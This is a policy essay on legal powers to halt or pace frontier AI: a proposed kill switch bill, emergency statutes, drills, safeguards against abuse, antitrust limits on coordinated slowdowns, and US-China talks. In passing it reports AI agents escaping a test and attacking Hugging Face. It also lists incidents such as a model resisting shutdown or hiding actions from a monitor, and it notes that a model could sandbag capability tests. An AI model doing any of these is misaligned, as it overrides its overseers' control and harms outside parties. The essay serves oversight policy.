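The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut a foreign laboratory off from American computing power, but would have much less to block if an American company were running its own model on its own chips.

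The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials and facilities. The Mercatus Center notes that its scope depends on the meaning of "national defense", which the statute defines to include homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness. A president might argue that this definition covers moving computing power away from risky research. In 2023 President Biden used the act for a milder order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion article in The Hill, called even that an abuse of a law meant to prevent wartime shortages. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

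Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, test its model, and tell it to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to its preamble, however, models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the rules, so it is unclear whether the rules cover an unreleased model that a company uses to automate its research.

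China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers accidents, natural disasters, public health emergencies and threats to public order. It lets governments close sites, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could spread the harm. These powers don't depend on whether a product is on sale, so officials could apply them to a data centre that serves only its owner. They are the broadest in the table and have the weakest safeguards, because Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop officials from using them.

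### The kill switch bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a power designed for AI. Lieu argues that officials have no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the response would run as follows:

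1. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes rules that oblige large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.
2. A company reports a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response.
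4. The company preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has complied. DHS then checks.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its actions from a monitor.

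The bill is narrower than its sponsors describe. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says DHS could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. The graduated steps that Lieu emphasizes, such as slowing a model before shutting it off, appear in the bill mainly as something DHS must consider when it writes the rules.

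The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during "structured testing". The year's best-known incident began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased prototype, but the drafters could not have known this, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, but the prototype would still have been outside the bill. A 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped much either, because even if it had run from OpenAI's first alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack's peak.

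Two thresholds could exclude models that the sponsors presumably want to cover. First, the company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate technology, none would qualify in the year of its release, because it would have no earnings from the year before. Second, the model must have needed more than $100 million of computing power. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A frontier model trained with half as many would fall below the threshold unless DHS also counted the experiments that led to it. DHS must update both definitions every year, and could use the updates to close these gaps or to extend the law well beyond what Congress intended.

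Two other federal bills would cover internal systems, but would only require companies to report on them. According to the think tank IFP, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that had shown it could materially speed up AI research. The reporting deadline in that bill is seven days, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Officials would learn of an acceleration much sooner than they do now, but would then have to persuade the company to slow down.

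### California's proposals

California may legislate first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A panel of experts then helped the state draft recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation from January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety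 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

The day after Newsom's announcement, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither plan specifies what evidence would justify an order. Whoever holds the power would have to decide what evidence is enough during the emergency, which Lieu wants to avoid.

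### What each kind of stop would require

Shutting down a public model is the easiest kind of stop. The company has to halt every copy, including those on other companies' cloud servers, and keep automatic systems from restarting them. Customers need a backup, especially those running hospitals or power grids. Bureau of AI recommends recording who can disable a system, how long that takes and what else breaks, then testing the answers, first in a discussion exercise and later in a live drill.

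Pausing research while leaving the public model running is harder. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP thinks the idea is too vague as it stands and suggests a more specific version. Experts would first set thresholds for the automated research most likely to do severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. The chips would keep earning money, so a pause would cost the company less than switching off a data centre.

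Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from customer work on the same chips. An AI agent that writes training code for its own company looks much like one that writes software for a client, and a company could mislabel research as customer work. Suppose inspectors examine 50 randomly chosen jobs of equal size. If 5% of all jobs are disguised research, the inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are, the chance falls to 39%. Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of the capacity of OpenAI's chips implies that even 1% of them could do the work of 200,000 researchers. Inspectors would therefore also need job logs and records of chip use that the company can't edit.

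A limit on how far capability may rise in a given period would be even harder. A proposed ballot measure in California would do something roughly like this by creating an AI safety commission of seven appointed members. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, according to Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances and could also issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

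Suppose a regulator let the METR time horizon of a company's best model double only once every six months. At the present pace, the company would reach the limit in 3.6 months and wait another 2.4. Over a year, the time horizon would grow fourfold instead of tenfold. If the tests could be wrong by 20% either way, the company might have to stop about a month too early or could stop about a month too late. It would also have to test models repeatedly during training, and test them with the tools that agents use, since better tools can raise capability without new training. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests could defeat the limit.

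| Measure | What officials and companies need | What a drill has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a public model | A list of every running copy, and backup systems for critical users | How long the last copy takes to stop, and which services fail |
| Pause research workloads | Tamper-proof job records, and saved copies of unfinished training runs | Whether inspectors find planted research jobs, and whether work resumes intact |
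| Cap capability growth | Agreed tests, and access to models during training | Whether two teams get the same result, including on a model told to hide its ability |

### A method for finding the missing capabilities

A stop order helps only if someone detects the danger and an agency knows it is responsible for the problem. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out what a government needs without predicting which crisis will come first.

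One team starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, the team chooses three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the outcome and whether a person approved the decisive action. It then looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. This brings in scenarios that planners might otherwise overlook. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism, and its list of needed capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

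For each capability, such as cutting off access to a deployed model, the team then asks in each scenario whether it is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Raters also score how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others.

In the pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 at once. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work is 28%. At 95% each, it is 54%. A government that prepared half of the list might get almost no protection against such a crisis.

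The raters also judged that the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was much larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). Governments already have public health and cybersecurity agencies, which probably explains much of the difference.

Coordination, such as mobilizing the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. However, mobilizing institutions could decisively change the outcome in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model could do so in 32%, the most of any measure. A stop power therefore seems worth having, but officials would need the coordination first to use it.

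Little evidence supports these numbers. Members of the research team did the ratings themselves, mostly for measures that no government has tried. They also assumed that every later step in the response would work, which may make the earlier steps look more decisive than they are. The team considers its rankings tentative and says that the method doesn't determine when to act. But its most practical recommendation, to choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis in advance, would be sensible even if half the ratings were wrong.

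In 2024 a group of American researchers similarly proposed that a federal body, perhaps the AI Safety Institute, regularly interview employees of the leading AI companies to detect threats, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 IFP was still asking Congress to give the center 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and to let it station people inside the companies.

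### The case against stop powers

Opponents fear that officials will use emergency powers when there is no emergency. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that concern about catastrophic AI risks could normalize using such powers "before any actual emergency occurs". Justice Robert Jackson expressed a similar worry in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", a line quoted in *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

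American presidents seldom give up emergency powers. In 1976 a Senate committee was appalled to find four national emergencies in effect, according to the Cato Institute, which counted 50 in early 2026. The legal blog Notice & Comment gives a figure of 54, up from 30 in 2013. These counts don't show what share of emergencies end on time, and many of the old ones are the legal basis for sanctions, which governments often mean to last. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes two law professors' view that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks".

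A president can also declare an emergency to get around Congress. President Trump did so in 2019 to fund a border wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to pay for (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Illegal crossings were near a 40-year low, and he said he "didn't need to do this". Congress tried to block the funding and failed.

The law makes such failures likely. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto, so 34 senators can keep it going. In 1976 Congress intended a simple majority of both chambers to be enough, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling invalidated that procedure. A temporary power over AI could become permanent in the same way if it continued until Congress voted to end it.

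AI adds a danger of favouritism, because a single order can take away a company's main product while its competitors keep selling theirs. Some observers suspected a political motive behind the Fable 5 order. IFP supports preparing for pacing but warns against a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious ones at a disadvantage. The Civitas Institute objects to presidents acting alone. Congress has held dozens of hearings on AI and has so far chosen not to impose checks on its release, and the institute argues that this does not entitle a president to impose them.

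### Safeguards against abuse

The opposing argument is that a government without legal powers will improvise them. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends building institutions and flexible legal authority now, while imposing few rules on companies, because waiting until the danger is clear would leave too little time. The Fable 5 order supports this argument, since officials lacked a suitable law and stretched another to fit. But critics of emergency powers fear flexible authority most. A reasonable compromise would let an agency update technical thresholds, which go out of date, while Congress sets how long each order can last, what it can cover and how it is reviewed.

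Time limits are the most important of these safeguards because if an order lapses unless lawmakers renew it, a majority in either chamber can end it by doing nothing. The Cato Institute wants national emergencies to expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and IEEPA declarations within 90. A bill with a 30-day limit passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. The bill went no further, and its supporters had not reintroduced it in the next Congress when the foundation wrote.

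For AI, the time limits could be shorter at first, when officials know least. The durations below are illustrative. The last two columns show how far capability could grow during the order at two speeds, and therefore how far a competitor that kept working could advance.

| Who must agree | Order lapses after | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
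| One named official | 3 days | 2% | 16% |
| A second agency and a judge | 14 days | 9% | 100% |
| Congress | 60 days, renewable | 46% | about 20-fold |

At the current pace of AI progress, a mistaken three-day stop would do a company little lasting damage, so officials could reasonably order one on weak evidence. Late in an intelligence explosion, a two-month stop could decide which company or country led the field. But a justified stop would also prevent the most harm then, so the time limits can't simply be shortened as progress speeds up. Congress would instead need to be able to vote within two weeks.

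If officials publish their reasons for an order, outsiders can judge whether it has a basis. Officials could publish the legal ground, the threshold and the test results within a day, and withhold working attack code until companies had fixed the flaws it exploits. The kill switch bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it exempts company submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

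Court review matters only if the court rules quickly. The bill gives companies 60 days to file a case but sets no deadline for the court to decide it. American courts have also long deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists, according to Notice & Comment. A law could require a decision within seven days, put the burden of proof on the government, and give the court technical experts with security clearance. A Notice & Comment article defends emergency measures, but only for stable democracies with active courts and clear expiry dates. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the law professor Ilya Somin, one of the sharpest critics of such powers, wants short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer court review, so defenders and critics agree on much of the design.

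Favouritism would be easier to detect if orders applied equally to all developers. An order would specify a test result rather than a company, and officials would have to run the same test on comparable models within a few days. Under this rule, officials in June would have had to test the weaker models that Anthropic said matched Fable 5's results, then either restrict those too or explain why the same result was dangerous in only one model.

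A restart rule should specify what the company has to fix, who checks the repairs, and what happens if officials don't reply. Under the kill switch bill, a company's request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary doesn't reply, and the order has no expiry date. That default makes sense for the first few days, when lifting an order by accident could be disastrous. But once an independent evaluator has confirmed the repairs, the order should end if officials don't reply. Otherwise, they could keep a company closed by ignoring it. American banking law already has some of these features, including named decision-makers and an audit of every use.

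### What the safeguards leave unsolved

Since the Fable 5 order, officials may only need to ask a company to stop or slow its AI work, and a court can't review a request that nobody wrote down. Requiring officials to log these requests would help only if they complied, although leaving one out would be risky because the company's own records could expose it.

An order to stop AI work also can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, or reach a laboratory in another country. A domestic law can't fully protect against a government that wants the most capable system for itself. Concentration of power is one of the four crises that Mengesha and colleagues consider, and an official with authority to halt every AI company could help cause it by exempting the one that served the government. Requiring agreement from a second agency and a judge makes that harder, but only while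 both are independent.

Officials can't halt research that companies keep secret, so any power to stop it depends on requiring companies to report their internal systems. An order to stop work may also expire before anyone has solved the problem. Congress would then have to decide whether to renew it on uncertain evidence, while competitors and investors pressed for work to resume.

### Requirements for a stop power

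An inspector could check each of these from the law, published records or a drill. The numbers are judgements suited to the pace of late 2026.

1. The law names the official who can order a stop, a deputy, and the second agency that must agree within three days.
2. The power covers systems that a company uses only internally, and officials can use it when a written threshold is crossed, before any harm occurs.
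3. Twice a year, including once at a weekend, officials issue an unannounced practice order. They record the time from the first call until the last running copy of a test model stops, including copies on other companies' servers.
4. In these drills, inspectors find at least 95% of planted research jobs that the company has disguised as customer work.
5. Every order carries an expiry date, and only a recorded vote in Congress can extend it beyond 14 days.
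6. Officials publish their reasons within 24 hours and give the court and designated members of Congress the full evidence.
7. A court rules within seven days of a challenge. The order stays in force until the court rules or the order expires.
8. Within five days, officials test comparable models from other companies, publish which ones cross the same threshold, and apply the same order to them.
9. Every order lists its restart conditions. Once an independent evaluator confirms that the company has met them, the order lapses after three days unless officials publish a reason to continue it.
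10. Officials and companies each log every informal request to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. An auditor outside the executive branch compares the two logs every quarter and reviews every formal order within 90 days.

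## Acting together when rivals do not trust one another

A government can order the companies under its jurisdiction to stop, but their foreign competitors can carry on. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with downloadable weights trail the best American ones by about eight months. If American companies halved their pace while the others kept theirs, that lead would last 16 months. If the Americans paused, it would last eight months, or somewhat longer because Chinese companies learn partly from American models.

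### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue. The table shows how well A does, in invented points. In the last column, both companies have promised to slow down, and inspectors catch 80% of secret violations. When inspectors catch one, the other company resumes before losing any ground.

| Choices | A's result without inspections | A's result with inspections |
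|---|---|---|
| A continues, B slows | 4 | 1.6 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| A slows, B continues | 0 | 0.8 |

Without inspections, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both continue and each get 1, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in summer 2026.

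With inspections, cheating a partner who slows down earns 1.6 instead of 3. A would still continue if it were sure that B would cheat, but slowing down is better if the chance that B will comply is more than about one in eight. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Verification can therefore work without being perfect, but it has to be quick, because a partner who learns of a violation months later has already fallen behind.

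The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that the situation is so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one company's stopping makes it easier for others to follow. In the table, continuing without inspections always gains A one point. If A believes that its own work adds a risk of disaster that outweighs that point, it should slow down whatever B does. So the companies may fail to slow down because they distrust one another or because they think the danger is small, and inspections solve only the problem of distrust.

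A shared trigger helps with both problems. The companies agree beforehand that a particular test result will start a slowdown for all of them, so nobody gives up a lead until then. The result also gives everyone the same evidence of danger at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Once the slowdown starts, each company is again tempted to cheat, so the agreement still needs inspections.

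### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

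A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to a headline from The Information in The AI Daily Brief. Meta's leaders were less united. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone powerful AI would guard against control by a few companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

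Critics said the signatories of "Pacing The Frontier" wanted rules that would protect their employers from competition, were showing off their virtue and were naive about China. O'Callahan (2026), who signed as a Google engineer, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knows is sincere. But sincere employees can still work for companies that would profit from the rules. The Heritage Foundation, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, calls a centralized partnership between government and large AI companies the "ultimate threat" and prefers competition as a safeguard.

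Critics also asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The signatories answered that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing alone. That is a good answer for someone who thinks the risk is moderate, but a weaker one for someone like Drake Thomas of Anthropic, a signatory who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. The signatories agree that the world needs a way to slow AI development, but they would probably disagree about when to use it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

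### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Sponsors of state AI safety laws ask the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders can verify |
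| 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agree |
| 14 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says it will not wait for an antitrust exemption |
| 15 | OpenAI confirms that it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |
| 18 | Four subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI |

The lawmakers made their request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower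 pace within nine hours.

The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The outcome may depend on whether a court considers public expressions of support an agreement, but the suit already gives companies a reason not to ask for permission.

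*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) points out that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself. However, competition makes slowing down alone unattractive.

President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration has called the exemption request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, though they too propose a structure for safety talks.

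Antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption as well. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers. If that doubt is right, guidance could protect joint testing and the sharing of warnings, but perhaps not an agreement to slow down.

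Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The FTC and the Justice Department have been revising their guidance on collaboration between competitors since February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to include clear protection for AI safety work. But agency guidance does not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.

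The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for government-approved voluntary agreements. The agreement could include a procedure for coordinated slowdowns. In August 2020, five months after the national emergency began, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would grow 2.6-fold in five months, so the companies would need approval before a crisis. A defence also helps only once a lawsuit is under way. In a related bill on sharing threat information, IFP wants courts to dismiss protected cases promptly, before companies have to hand over internal documents.

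### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

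Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the promise. Even a written version would not cover a civilian company that automates its own research.

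The incident channel could be more useful in the first days of a crisis. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know what happened, and OpenAI took 12 days to recognize its own agents' main attack on Hugging Face. A warning through this channel would also leave each government to decide what to do, as WHO's declaration did in January 2020.

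### Agreements prepared in advance

Several groups have proposed more than a channel. The preparation times below are rough estimates, except for Plan A's, which comes from its scenario.

| Proposal | Time needed before a crisis | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's shared guidelines | Several months | Rivals will follow rules that do not bind them |
| IFP's verification programme | Two years or more | Engineers will finish in time, and nobody will hide a large data centre |
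| AI 2040's Plan A | About three years | Both governments will give up secrecy |
| Chatham House's ready-made instruments | About a year, then regular updates | The prepared text will fit the actual crisis |
| Prohibition now | Long enough to pass laws and persuade other countries | Others will join before they overtake |

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with the companies on guidelines that set the thresholds IFP proposes for pacing research. American and Chinese officials could then use their new dialogue to develop common guidelines. The best argument for this is that it requires little and would be useful even if no intelligence explosion came. Companies from both countries have already signed a common text, the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But companies can easily revise their own promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done.

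Verification is meant to make such promises believable. IFP describes four methods:

- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, which reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips confirms particular facts about their use without exposing the data.
- Inspectors automatically rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the company declared.
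- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory erased.

None of these methods is mature, and IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP proposes a contest in which teams would run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. The contest would be especially useful because it would measure how often inspectors catch violations, which largely determines whether an agreement can hold.

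At the current pace, AI systems could reach a time horizon of 500 working hours in about 15 months, probably before these methods are ready. An agreement made before they are would need cruder checks, such as large-scale inspections or closed data centres. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for undeclared sites, using satellite images and records of chip sales.

IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips, which it thinks could help extend the American lead to more than two years. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to see pacing as a way of keeping it behind. Chinese observers already have doubts. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a possible pause in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation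 of nearly $1 trillion.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much more ambitious deal, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and delay building AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. Publishing all research makes violations easier to see and reduces the reward for racing, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can read. But both governments regard AI as a military technology, and people outside the deal could read the research too. Even in the scenario, the deal comes only just in time. The project therefore also offers domestic measures in *How to pace the US frontier*. The options Mowshowitz favours include requiring companies to make a documented case that a system is safe and reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

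Chatham House recommends preparing international instruments before a crisis, because governments may be willing to sign for only a short time afterwards. For example, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. WHO's members, by contrast, took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. A prepared text about AI would go out of date much faster than one about reactors, and a takeoff might not include an event like Chernobyl that makes governments willing to sign.

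Other critics want a ban now instead of tools for a later pause. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI asking them to pause, and quoted their past promises to stop if they could not control their systems. The next month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, as Reason described in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The strongest argument for a ban is that it does not depend on anyone recognizing an intelligence explosion in time. Inspectors could also check a general halt to large training runs more easily than a limit on particular kinds of research.

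A ban would also give up medical and scientific benefits, perhaps to avert a danger that would never have come, and an American law would not bind China. Under the rule for acting under uncertainty, a measure that gives up this much is justified only if the probability of disaster is high or there is good reason to think that waiting would reveal little. Mowshowitz does not think a full pause is warranted yet but says that could change quickly. People who favour a ban also have reason to support work on verification, because an international ban would need it as much as a slowdown would.

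### Requirements for a joint slowdown

An auditor could check these from documents or exercises. As before, the numbers are judgements.

1. Every American company whose best model is within six months of the leading one has signed the same agreement. It states which test result starts a slowdown, which work stops, and when work may resume.
2. The government has approved the agreement under a law that also protects the companies from private lawsuits. An antitrust official attends every meeting and keeps minutes, and the companies do not discuss prices or customers.
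3. Twice a year, specialists try to hide forbidden training runs in participating data centres. Inspectors find at least 80% of them within 14 days.
4. Inspectors can locate at least 95% of the advanced AI chips that each participant is known to have bought.
5. Inspectors report a confirmed violation to all participants within 24 hours, and the agreement states when the others may resume work.
6. The United States and China have a written definition of an AI incident and named officials on duty at all hours. Each side answers an unannounced monthly test call within an hour.
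7. Both governments publish any commitment within a week, in matching English and Chinese texts.
8. In a yearly exercise, every participant confirms within seven days of a simulated trigger that it has slowed down, and inspectors check a sample of these reports.
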